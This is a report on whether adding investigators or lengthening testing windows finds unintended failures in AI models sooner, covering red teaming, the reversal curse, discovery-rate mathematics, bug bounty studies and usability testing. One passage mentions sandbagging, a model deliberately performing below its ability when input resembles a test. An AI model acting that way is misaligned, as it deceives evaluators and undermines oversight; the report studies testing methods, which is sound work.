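# More investigators or more testing time: what finds failures in AI models sooner

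## Investigators, testing windows and undiscovered failures

Companies that develop AI models test them for unwanted behaviour before and after release, but some faults come to light only after months or years of use. Occasionally a few ordinary questions would have revealed the fault earlier, but nobody thought to ask them. A developer or regulator who wants to catch such faults sooner can add investigators or give the existing ones more time. Adding investigators gives more people access to an unreleased model, while adding time means delaying the release or extending the period in which only the company's own staff use the model.

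In this report, a failure is model behaviour that the developer did not intend and would want to correct. An investigator is a person, a team or an AI system that looks for failures. An investigator needs tools and a hypothesis, which is a specific guess about how the model might fail, such as "The model gives worse medical advice late in a long conversation". "The model may be unreliable" is too vague to test. The testing window is the calendar time investigators have to test a model before a given step, such as release or internal use, so one model can have several windows that close on different days.

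Much of this work is called red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail so that the developer can correct the failure. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of questions or tasks, so it tests only what its makers thought of when they wrote it, whereas red teamers can form new guesses as they go. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to prepare, counts this flexibility as a key advantage. It also reports that results vary with the team's make-up, its instructions and the number of rounds it gets, and warns that a team that finds no risk has not shown that the risk is low.

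### From checkpoint to general release

Frontier models, the most capable models of their day, go through roughly the same steps. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its broad base of information. In post-training, the developer refines the model for use. Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, which can already be tested. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, according to Bengio and colleagues. At this stage, the testers are nearly always the developer's own staff. Companies guard their checkpoints. OpenAI, for example, lists checkpoint encryption and stricter isolation among its precautions for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

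Next comes internal deployment, when the company uses the model for real work before outsiders have access. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this period lasts weeks or months. Anthropic, for instance, made its Mythos Preview model available internally at least six weeks before announcing it. Any employee who uses the model may come across a failure, though most are doing other work and not looking for one.

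Formal tests do not always precede internal use. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), the evaluation group METR urged developers to test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use. OpenAI describes a "blocking" evaluation of Astra's alignment, meaning that internal use had to wait for it. External testing may happen earlier or later. In *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether external safety tests came before broad internal deployment, with answer options that included "before", "partial" and "after".

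The last tests before release may overlap with internal use. The developer's red teams work on these tests alongside outsiders approved by the company, such as contracted specialists, evaluation organisations and government institutes. The news item *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the US government has said it will evaluate cutting-edge models before their public release. Outside red teams can find problems that staff miss, but they often have limited access to the model.

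A model may be released in two stages. Axios (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers and software developers "in the coming days". The company kept the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. General release extends testing from the selected customers to anybody with an account. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and although few of them are looking for failures, some will encounter one.

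At each step, more people can test the model and more time has passed. So when a failure turns up after general release, the date it was found is not enough on its own to determine whether more testers or more testing time led to the discovery.

### Three reasons why a failure stays unknown

Some failures stay hidden because no existing method can reveal them. An investigator may suspect that a model performs below its ability when the input resembles a test, but have no reliable way to check. Experiments have produced this behavior, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues add that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to an output. Adding testers or another month of testing will not help much until someone builds a better tool, which one competent team can then use.

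Other failures stay hidden because nobody with access to the model could run the method that would find them. The leading companies have internal systems more capable than any the public can use, and they keep much of what they learn in training private. Building a comparable model to test instead would cost an outsider hundreds of millions of dollars. The remedy is to let outsiders test the internal systems, and one capable team may be enough.

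The remaining reason a failure goes undiscovered is that nobody thinks to test for it, even when the tools and access exist and the test might take only an afternoon. Bengio and colleagues write that testing before deployment "cannot anticipate all future failure modes". They group this problem with missing methods, under gaps in scientific understanding, but a missing idea needs a different remedy from a missing tool. One of their examples is a borderline case between the two, because somebody had to suspect a link between tone and accuracy before anyone could measure it. Language models fine-tuned (trained further) to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's mistaken belief, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

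The number of independent investigators matters in itself only when a failure goes undiscovered because nobody has thought of the right hypothesis. Each new person then brings different knowledge and habits, which might lead to the right guess. This holds only if the investigators' guesses do not come from the same instructions, training or discussion. A hundred testers working from one checklist, for example, contribute only the ideas of whoever wrote it. When the method or access is missing instead, extra people only add labour, which helps if there is work to share but not if the necessary tool or permission is unavailable.

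The division is less clear in practice. Inventing a method also takes ideas, and people who gain access to a model notice oddities they would not have guessed from outside. More time can also supply a missing hypothesis, since the same people may think of it months later.

### A missing hypothesis: the reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, September 2023) showed that a language model that has learned a fact in the form "A is B" often cannot produce A when asked about B. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

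To isolate the effect, the researchers invented people, so that no model could have seen them in earlier training. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on 30 facts in which the name came first and 30 in which the description came first ("The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne"), each in 30 paraphrases. When questions followed the order of the training text, the largest GPT-3 gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time and the right description from the name 50% of the time. The second figure is lower partly because descriptions are harder to match word for word. In the opposite order, the model's accuracy was 0.1% at best. For the facts it had learned name first, it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models did no better than small ones, and Meta's Llama-1 failed in the same way.

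The test on real people was cruder. GPT-4 could identify the parents of 1,000 celebrities 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 child-parent pairs. Given the parent, it named the child in only 33% of those pairs, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative because they could not inspect GPT-4's training data and because OpenAI may have trained the model to withhold personal information. Llama-1 models without any such training were also better at naming parents than children, which makes it less likely that privacy training fully explains the result.

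They suggest a simple cause. A model of this kind learns by predicting what comes next, so training on a sentence that runs from A to B adjusts it to predict B after A, but need not make it predict A after B. The limitation applies to what the model has stored in training. If the prompt itself contains the sentence "A is B", the model can easily reverse it.

The discovery took until 2023 because nobody had thought to ask the question backwards, not because the method was difficult or the models were unavailable. The celebrity test needs a list of names and two plain questions, and paying customers had been able to query GPT-3 for most of the three years since its debut. There were also earlier hints, as researchers who edited single facts inside models had found that a change in one direction did not carry over to the other. Co-authors Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland came upon the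 effect while working on an earlier paper about situational awareness in language models.

This case shows that a missing hypothesis can delay a discovery by years, but it cannot show whether more investigators or more time would have shortened the delay. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li published the same finding a few days after the first group, having trained models from scratch. Roger Grosse and colleagues reached it at about the same time by estimating how much each training example influences a model's output. Three groups found the failure using different approaches, which gives some support to the idea that more investigators would have found it sooner. But they found it almost together, after years in which nobody had, which suggests that research on how models store facts first had to reach a certain point.

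Work on the reversal curse moved quickly once the idea was published. By March 2024, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues had proposed training on reversed text as well, in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They also explained that large amounts of data had not solved the problem because, even among trillions of words and word fragments, most facts turn up too rarely to appear in both orders.

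For people who use strong models the reversal curse is now largely history. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia, and counted only facts that a model could reproduce in their original context. GPT-5, answering at once, recalled 82.9% of them when the question ran in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form the reverse questions were no harder at all, so the link is there and the difficulty lies in retrieving it. (These figures do not measure progress since GPT-4, whose test turned on celebrities' little-known parents.)

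The reversal curse persists for people who train models. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models given standard training still scored close to 0% on reversed new facts in all four tests. When the training also required the model to fill in the first half of a fact, scores rose, to 45% on invented celebrities for a version of Google's Gemma 3. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data instead and raised a small model's score from near zero to about 50%.

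### People, days and their product

The claim under examination is that more independent investigators would find an overlooked failure sooner. The rival claim is that a longer testing window would let the existing investigators find it sooner.

People often measure testing effort in investigator-days, the number of investigators multiplied by the days each one works. Ten people working for thirty days and a hundred people working for three both come to 300. The two are equivalent for work that divides neatly, such as going through a long list of prepared prompts, but they may differ greatly when finding a failure depends on a hypothesis no one has thought of yet. Suppose that only someone who has studied how models store facts would think of asking a question backwards. A group of a hundred is more likely than a group of ten to include such a person, though how much more likely depends on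 how different the hundred are from one another. The test takes an afternoon, so three days is enough time to run it.

Having fewer investigators with more time can also be an advantage. If a failure appears only after a model has worked on one task for two weeks, none of the hundred will see it in three days, but any of the ten could. Ideas can also take time. Balesni and Stickland had theirs while working on a different project, and nobody could have scheduled it. If a developer reports 300 investigator-days of red teaming, readers therefore need to know the number of people and the number of days separately, and have some account of where the testers got their ideas, to judge which of these failures the testers had a fair chance of finding.

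## How the number of people and the length of time enter the chance of finding a failure

Suppose a model has one unknown failure. An investigator's discovery rate, r, is their chance per day of finding it. If r stays constant, the chance that the investigator still hasn't found the failure shrinks by the same proportion every day. After T days of work, it is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 0.1 a day, that chance is 37% after 10 days and 14% after 20.

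A group of independent investigators misses the failure only if every member does, so their chances of missing it multiply. If N people each find the failure at the same rate r per day, the probability that they all miss it over T days is e^(−rNT). One person who works NT days has the same probability of missing it. For a given number of person-days, the split between people and days therefore doesn't change the chance of success, but a larger group finishes sooner. Ten people have the same chance of finding the failure in 10 days as one person has in 100.

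### People who would never think of it

Equal rates suit a failure that anyone would notice sooner or later. They do not suit the reversal curse, where most testers could have worked for months without asking a question backwards. If rates differ, let f(T) be the average of e^(−rT) over everybody who might do the testing. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person misses the failure for T days. N people chosen independently all miss it with probability f(T)^N, while one person working NT days misses it with probability f(NT). The two are related by

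f(T)^N ≤ f(NT),

so the group is never more likely to miss the failure than the lone investigator with the same number of investigator-days.

If a given person has a chance x of missing the failure in T days, that person has a chance x^N of missing it in NT days. The lone investigator's risk is therefore the average of x^N, and the group's risk is the average of x, raised to the power N. Because the curve x^N bends upwards, Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages, implies that the group's risk is no higher than the lone investigator's. For example, suppose half of people have a 0.2 chance of missing the failure and the other half are certain to miss it. When N is 2, the lone investigator's risk is 0.52 and the group's is 0.36. For N above 1, the two risks are equal only if everybody has the same rate. By the same reasoning, f(T)² is at most f(2T), so when a budget doubles, doubling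 the people is at least as good as doubling the time.

The advantage of adding investigators over adding testing time depends on how much the investigators differ. In an invented example, only one investigator in ten could ever form the right hypothesis, and that investigator finds the failure at a rate of 0.1 a day.

| Investigators | Days each | Investigator-days | Chance of finding the failure |
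|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.73 |
| 10 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.65 |

Ten people with unlimited time are less likely to find the failure than twenty people with ten days, because there is a 35% chance that none of the ten could ever have the idea needed to find it.

The longer an investigator tests without finding the failure, the less likely it is that they could form the hypothesis at all. A randomly chosen investigator has a 10% chance of being able to form it on the first day, but after 30 days without finding the failure, that chance is down to about 0.5%. A new investigator is then about 18 times as likely to find the failure on their first day as the original investigator is on day 31, even if the original investigator is the better tester in every other respect.

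The size of the gap depends on the numbers assumed. If the other nine are merely slow, with a rate of 0.001 a day, the lone investigator's chance over 100 days rises to 0.19, and the chance for ten people over 10 days rises to 0.53. Any investigator would then find the failure eventually, though a team of ten slow people would need 100 days on average. If only one person in a thousand could ever form the hypothesis, ten people would have at best a 1% chance of finding the failure. A developer would need about 700 people for an even chance of including one who could form it, and it is hard to imagine a single company assembling that many before release.

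### Preparation, shared outlook and waiting

The inequality rests on four assumptions, each of which can fail: that a person starts searching on the first day, that people's ideas are independent, that one lucky guess is enough, and that somebody could make the guess today.

New investigators often need time to learn the system, get their tools running and find out what earlier testers did. If preparation takes nine days per person, ten people with 10 days each have only one useful day each, and their chance of finding the failure falls from 0.48 to 0.09. Five people with 20 days each have 11 useful days each and a chance of 0.29, the highest for any even split of 100 investigator-days. If preparation takes two days, the larger group still has the better chance, 0.43 compared with 0.35, and at about five days the chances are equal. A developer who wants to benefit from many short visits therefore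 has good reason to cut preparation time first, for example by providing working tools and decent documentation.

Ten people with similar training can all think alike. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they share a single outlook, so that either all of them could form the hypothesis or none could. If they do share one, their chance of finding the failure is 0.10, the same as for one person working for 100 days. Averaged over both possibilities, their chance is about 0.29 instead of 0.48. Hiring ten more people with the same outlook would add almost nothing to that chance.

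Software engineers know this problem from systems that run several separately written versions of a program, in the hope that they will not all fail together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that such systems are more reliable than a single version, but no agreement on how much more, and they trace the difficulty to assumptions about independence. Dependence also matters when testers combine several methods of finding faults, and counting the testers does not measure it. The benefit of combining methods depends on how good each one is and on how far they depend on one another, as Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) showed in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*.

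Some discoveries take several steps, each building on the last. A tester may have to notice an odd answer before suspecting what causes it. Suppose finding a failure takes two such steps, and each person completes either step at a rate of 0.01 a day. One person working for 100 days completes both with probability 0.26. If ten people work separately for 10 days, the probability that at least one of them completes both is only 0.05, because hardly anyone has time for the second step. If the ten immediately tell each other what they have noticed, any of them can do the second step, and the probability is again 0.26.

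But people who share everything from the start may come to think alike. It seems sensible to have investigators form their first guesses separately and share what they notice afterwards. However, sharing does not shorten a step that takes a fixed time, such as the two weeks of work on one task in the earlier example.

Finally, a hypothesis may depend on something that has not happened yet, such as a new use of the model or a result from another laboratory. If such an event comes at random, once in 100 days on average, it has a 10% chance of happening within 10 days and an 18% chance within 20 days. Unless somebody guesses the hypothesis without waiting for the event, the chance of finding the failure cannot exceed these figures, and only a longer window can raise that limit, however many investigators there are.

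Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point out that researchers often know the same open problems and the same possible lines of attack, so when a problem is widely known, its solution is within reach of many of them too. This may be why three groups found the reversal curse at almost the same time. If so, extra testers a year earlier might have missed it, as everyone else did then.

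### Many failures and the 1/t law

A model usually has many unknown failures, and some are much easier to find than others. Software researchers have long studied how discovery slows in such cases. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability*, Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) start from the formula used above, in which a bug that affects a share E of all random tests survives t tests with probability e^(−Et). In a program with one or a few bugs, the chance that the next test finds a bug therefore falls exponentially. In large programs it falls much more slowly, roughly as k/t for a constant k, which Edward Adams first measured in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. A program that should run for 10,000 hours between failures therefore needs at least about 10,000 hours of testing.

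*A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) derives a related limit. A fault with failure rate λ can cause a failure after time t only if it has survived until then, so on average it contributes λe^(−λt) to the program's failure rate. This contribution is small when λ is large, because testers have almost certainly removed the fault, and also when λ is small, because the fault is probably still there but rarely causes a failure. The contribution peaks at 1/(et), when λ equals 1/t. A program that began with N faults therefore has a failure rate of at most N/(et) after time t, whatever the individual rates are. With 100 faults and 1,000 hours of use, the limit is one failure every 27 hours.

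The bound was checked against three experimental programs, treated as one system with 31 known faults. Most of the observed times to failure were longer than the bound's minimum, as they should be.

Discoveries follow 1/t when the faults' rates span many orders of magnitude, with about as many faults between 0.01 and 0.1 a day as between 0.1 and 1. The bound alone does not produce this slow decline. If all the faults had the same rate, testers would find most of them in one burst and then very few. When the rates are spread out, testers on day 10 are mostly finding faults with rates near 0.1 a day, and on day 100 faults with rates near 0.01 a day, because they have already found most of the faults with higher rates.

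If a system has 23 failures in every tenfold range of rates, testers find about one a day on day 10 and one every ten days on day 100. They find 23 between day 1 and day 10, another 23 by day 100, and another 23 by day 1,000. Doubling the testing time adds about seven discoveries, whether from 10 days to 20 or from 100 to 200. Doubling the number of identical testers adds no more than that. Böhme and Falk, in *Fuzzing*, found the same pattern with automated testing programs: finding each additional bug in the same time required exponentially more machines.

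The 1/t law is an approximation, even for software. Brady and colleagues argue that it should hold for any large program once the tests far outnumber the original bugs but remain far fewer than the possible inputs. Adams's data fit it over several orders of magnitude, though the easiest bugs followed a steeper curve. In a later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield cite research in which fault rates follow a log-normal distribution (bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale), and they derive a less pessimistic bound from it.

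Bishop and Bloomfield assume that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged, which is more doubtful for AI models than for ordinary programs. A programmer can often change a few lines without affecting the rest, but retraining a model to correct one failure may make another more common or introduce a new one.

The constant k depends on what the testers cover, which is why Brady and colleagues care about who does the testing. Suppose a team runs all its tests on one-tenth of a uniform program. That tenth ends up as clean as if the team had run ten times as many tests on the whole, and the team sees failures less and less often. The other nine-tenths are as faulty as before. The team's record is therefore almost no guide to how the program will behave for customers, who will use it differently. The "Murphy's law" of the title is that testing removes only the bugs that the chosen tests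 expose, and leaves the rest to appear when the use of the program changes.

A new tester with different habits starts near the top of a new curve, where discoveries are frequent. In the system with 23 failures per tenfold range, the first team makes one discovery every ten days by day 100. A newcomer who covers different ground of the same size and quality makes one a day on the tenth day of work. Brady and colleagues report that in their own software development work, a team soon reaches diminishing returns, and another tester who then takes over often finds important bugs quickly. They are describing experience, not a measurement, but it fits the mathematics. Bishop and Bloomfield get a similar result when the program's use changes and the tester stays the same. A program that enters a new mode of use has no effective testing time in that mode, so failures jump and then decline again in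 a saw-tooth pattern.

Brady and colleagues advise having different people design or run the stages of testing, and running those stages in parallel. A tester who starts after several others have removed the easy bugs will spend much of the time finding nothing. They add that long testing in the field is still very important for dependable systems. The advice depends on testers covering different ground. A newcomer who repeats the first team's tests will find failures at the same declining rate as if the first team had continued. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) later took up this idea in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, a study of bug bounties, and measured a slower decline than 1/t.

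### Learning from one test before running the next

In the calculations so far, an investigator who runs a test and finds no failure learns only that the test found none. Often a result also helps in choosing the next test, which is a reason to run tests in sequence rather than all at once. Economists have studied this choice in research and development, where a sponsor can back several designs at once or try them one at a time.

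In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), Richard Nelson, an economist at the American research institute RAND, concluded that parallel projects are most worthwhile when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the finished system. The wartime effort to build an atomic bomb met at least the second condition. American officials at first backed five ways of producing the material for the bomb, and their ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943.

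Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, returns to an example that Nelson published in 1961, in which an air force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each has a 0.4 probability of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise, it needs another $100 million and 50 months. Building a single prototype and finishing it takes an average of $90 million and 58 months. Building two at once and finishing the better one lowers the averages to $88 million and 50.8 months. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three at once is best.

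Scherer points out that Nelson left out an option: the air force could build one prototype and start another only if the first proved poor. With up to three attempts, the average cost falls to $80.4 million, but the project takes 65.7 months. Working in series is therefore cheaper but slower than working in parallel. The saving comes entirely from being able to stop after a success, because in this example the designers learn nothing from a failed prototype about the next one.

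A sponsor can also combine parallel and series work. In Scherer's example, each project has a 5% chance of success, and the sponsor wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest plan starts with 6 projects and then runs 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in the following periods, because an early success saves the cost of the later, larger groups. The case for working in series is stronger if completed projects improve the prospects of later ones, and weaker if projects under way at the same time can learn from each other.

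*Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) focuses on learning from tests. In its model, an engineer has a list of candidate designs, exactly one of which is best, and a test shows whether a given candidate is the best one. Each test costs money, and so does each round of waiting for results. If there are 100 equally likely candidates and a round of waiting costs as much as ten tests, the model's formula gives batches of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the engineer stops once the best design is found. The expected cost is that of 85 tests, compared with 110 for testing all the candidates at once and about 556 for testing them one at a time. The best batch size is smaller when tests are expensive and larger when they are slow.

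Unreliable tests also favour working in parallel, because each result gives less guidance for choosing the next test. Tests of language models can be unreliable because a model may answer the same question well one time and badly the next. If one result teaches a tester nothing useful for the next test, Loch and colleagues see no advantage in testing in sequence, except for an organisation that lacks the means to run its tests at the same time.

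When each result helps guide the next try, the search can be far shorter. Loch and colleagues repeat an example from the economist Herbert Simon, in which someone tries to open a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. There are 100^10 possible combinations, or 100 billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the person can solve the dials one by one, in about 500 tries on average. Without the clicks, no realistic number of people trying combinations blindly could open the safe as quickly.

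Their comparison of search problems to landscapes also fits the search for overlooked failures. On a hill with a single peak, a searcher can tell from every step whether they are getting closer, but on ground that is flat everywhere except at the right spot, a failed attempt gives no clue about where to look next. Searching for a failure nobody has thought of is often closer to the flat case. Before 2023, a tester could have asked GPT-4 thousands of questions in the usual order without getting any closer to asking one in reverse.

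The investigator is worse off than the engineer, whose list already contains the right answer, because the right hypothesis is missing from the investigator's list. A different person may add it. Once somebody has seen an odd result, the investigator can change one part of the question at a time, see which change matters and use that to choose the next test. A few people with several weeks may do this better than a crowd with an afternoon.

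## Evidence from software and usability testing on what each new tester adds

In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay on how volunteers built the Linux operating system, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that if enough people use and examine a program, somebody will soon notice any fault and the fix will be obvious to somebody. He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. The claim as worded can't be refuted, because whenever a bug is overlooked, a defender of the law can reply that too few people were looking. A more useful question is how much each additional tester finds, and researchers have collected data on it.

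### Bug bounties and the number of researchers

Much of the data comes from bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for valid reports of faults, usually ones an attacker could exploit. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd run these programmes for many companies and record who found what and when.

Maillart and colleagues studied the public reward records of 35 HackerOne programmes. Across programmes, the number of bugs grew as the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.14 times as many bugs. Individual contributions were very uneven. Among the more successful researchers in a programme, the number who reached a given bug count fell by about two-thirds each time the count doubled. Maillart and colleagues take this as support for Brady and colleagues' view that a tester soon reaches diminishing returns. Researchers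 also had a financial reason to move on, because the chance of finding another bug in the same programme fell faster than the reward for it rose.

The exponent does not show what would happen if a given programme recruited more people, because a company with a lot of complex software and generous rewards will attract more researchers and also have more bugs to find. The data are also records of rewards, so researchers who searched and found nothing probably do not appear in them. If everyone counted has found at least one bug, the numbers of bugs and researchers must rise together. The study had no data on hours worked, so a hundred researchers may have found no more bugs than ten would have found by each working ten times as long.

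After a programme's launch, discoveries fell roughly as 1/t^0.4. At that rate, a programme receives a third as many valid reports in week 16 as in week 1, compared with one-sixteenth under the 1/t law. Some programmes did not follow this curve. Twitter's discoveries stayed almost constant, and those of VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch. The average decline reflects both easy bugs running out and researchers leaving for newer programmes. In the simplest model that Maillart and colleagues fitted, each new launch in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing programme.

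Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, objected that causation could run the other way, since companies may join a platform because its existing programmes are receiving many reports. Ng worked at HackerOne, and the pair could use both private and public records, covering more than 50,000 valid reports. They used the number of data breaches in the news, which might frighten companies into joining, to isolate launches that did not depend on the platform's recent success. They found no significant effect of new programmes on old ones. They did find an effect of age, with programmes at the 75th percentile of age receiving about 2.6 fewer reports a month than those at the 25th, a large gap when the median programme received four.

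Sridhar's earlier thesis, also titled *Hacking for Good*, had reported the opposite on both points: new programmes did draw reports away from existing ones, and the data did not confirm that reports fall as a programme ages. With such fragile estimates, it is hard to tell how much of the decline comes from bugs running out and how much from researchers leaving. A longer testing window will add little if the bugs are running out, but if researchers are leaving, those who keep looking can still find bugs.

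### Letting more people into the same programme

A better test is to follow the same programme before and after it admits more people. *Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) did this with Bugcrowd's records from 2012 to mid-2021. Most programmes on the platform are private, meaning only invited researchers may take part, but 86 opened to everybody and stayed open. Compared with programmes that remained private, these gained on average about ten new researchers and 23 submissions a week. About six of those submissions described a previously unreported vulnerability, seven repeated a known one and the rest were invalid. The increase shrank after three or four weeks, but the programmes still did better than when they were private.

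The companies chose whether and when to open their programmes, so this was not an experiment. But before opening, those programmes had developed in much the same way as the ones that stayed private, which makes the comparison more convincing than one between unrelated programmes.

The newcomers found vulnerabilities that the invited researchers had missed, even though they were less accomplished. The average participant in a private programme had made 97 unique discoveries, compared with 11 in a public programme, and a submission to a private programme had about 1.8 times the odds of being new. Each additional year of private testing before a programme opened was associated with about 2.3 more unique vulnerabilities per week afterwards, as one would expect if the invited researchers had gradually run out of ideas. But Bugcrowd was growing throughout these years, so programmes that opened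 later may also have reached a larger crowd.

Extra people seem to add much less when they join a crowd that is already searching the same software. In spring 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, far more researchers than usual took part on Bugcrowd, presumably because many had lost work or been sent home, while the number of programmes grew only slightly faster than before. According to a summary published by CEPR, a network of economists, valid submissions rose sharply, but most of the additional ones were duplicates. Bugcrowd's clients pay only the first person to report a vulnerability, and the share of valid submissions that earned a payment fell to 16%, compared with 36–37% in 2019 and 2021.

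In the programmes that opened to the public, about 44% of the additional valid submissions were new. That figure is not strictly comparable with the share of submissions that earned money, because some programmes pay nothing. Still, the contrast suggests that a crowd is most useful on software it has not searched before. According to the summary, if there had been more programmes in 2020, the same surge of people would have made more than twice as many paid discoveries.

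Which testers join can matter more than how many. In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in its main bounty programme, by about 200% for the most sensitive systems. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, found that the programme then received about 13 more vulnerabilities a month, on a base of about 37. The number of first-time reporters each month hardly changed, but a small group of very productive newcomers accounted for much of the increase. Researchers who had taken part before the change found fewer vulnerabilities overall, though more in the most sensitive systems. The study covers only six months after the rewards rose, and the monthly gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 22 vulnerabilities. If the pattern holds, inviting many people is valuable partly because one of them may be exceptionally productive.

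None of these studies holds the total number of investigator-days constant. When ten researchers join a programme, they add both ideas and working hours, and the platforms' submission records do not separate the two. The evidence that different ideas help comes mainly from what newcomers found after strong testers had already been searching.

### Whether outsiders find different bugs

A company could hire more staff instead of using outsiders if both groups found the same faults. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) compared internal and outside reports for two web browsers, using 25,358 valid reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and 6,066 for Firefox.

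In both browsers, internal and outside reports differed significantly in the type of weakness, the component affected and the severity. Chromium's internal reports most often concerned code that read or wrote beyond the limits of a block of memory, while outside reports most often concerned code that used memory after releasing it. In Firefox, both groups most often reported the first kind of error. Outside reports for Firefox most often concerned the code that represents a web page's structure, while internal reports most often concerned the compiler for JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive.

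With thousands of reports, even a modest difference can be statistically significant, and the differences need not come from different ideas. Internal teams use automated tools on a large scale, which can skew their reports towards the faults those tools catch. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier Chromium study by the same group, therefore tried to separate manual from automated discoveries. Outsiders also have a financial reason to look for severe bugs. The cause may not matter much to a company that wants wider coverage, but it matters for the theory. An internal team might gain part of the advantage by using different tools or instructions.

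Atefi and colleagues also measured how often a second person independently reported a known vulnerability. In Chromium this happened to 8.6% of vulnerabilities in stable releases, the versions that ordinary people use, and 4.3% in development releases. The figures for Firefox were 9.3% and 12.4%. These rates probably understate the overlap in what different testers could find. Nobody can find a bug again after the developers have repaired it, and they repaired about a fifth within five days. Anyone who suspects that a bug is already known also has little reason to report it, since a duplicate usually earns nothing.

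Second reports of a bug were most common within days of the first and then became rare, though a few came much later. Atefi and colleagues infer that several people find a limited pool of easy bugs at about the same time, and that other bugs may stay hidden for long periods. A new tester who finds mainly the easy bugs adds little to the final total but may still find some of them a few days sooner.

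Overlap can also help estimate how many bugs everyone has missed. Suppose two teams each find 50 bugs and only five appear on both lists. The second team has found a tenth of the first team's bugs. If the teams search independently and every bug is equally easy to find, the second team has probably found about a tenth of all the bugs, so there are about 500 in total. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a later catch. If both teams tend to find the easy bugs, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

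Outside testers are also an imperfect substitute for attackers. Every Chromium vulnerability that Atefi and colleagues identified as exploited affected stable releases, but only 79% of outside reports involved stable releases. But they identified only 37 exploited vulnerabilities, while the 2021 study counted 170, so the comparison depends heavily on how exploited vulnerabilities are identified.

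### Five users, and different judges

Usability testers watch people use a product and note where they get stuck. They have argued for decades about how many people they need. In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (1993), Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer proposed a simple formula. If each user has a probability p of revealing a given problem, then n users will reveal a share

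1 − (1 − p)^n

of all the problems. As with independent investigators, the chances of missing a problem multiply. With an average p of about 0.31, five users reveal 84% of the problems, which is the source of the popular advice that five users are enough.

The formula treats every problem as equally easy to find. If half the problems instead have a p of 0.60 and the other half 0.02, the average is still 0.31, but the results are quite different.

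| Users | Share found if p is 0.31 for every problem | Share found if p is 0.60 for half and 0.02 for half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 5 | 84% | 54% |
| 15 | over 99% | 63% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 82% |

In the mixed case, five users find nearly all of the easy problems and about a tenth of the hard ones. A team using the simple formula would believe it had found 84% of the problems when it had found 54%. The error is most serious for problems that people overlook, because their p is low almost by definition.

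In *Testing Web Sites: Five Users Is Nowhere Near Enough* (2001), Jared Spool and Will Schroeder reported that the five-user rule failed when they watched people shop on commercial websites. The first five users revealed only a minority of the problems. A large site offers many routes to a purchase, so each new user may visit pages that nobody else in the test has seen. The rule works better for a small product with a narrow set of tasks.

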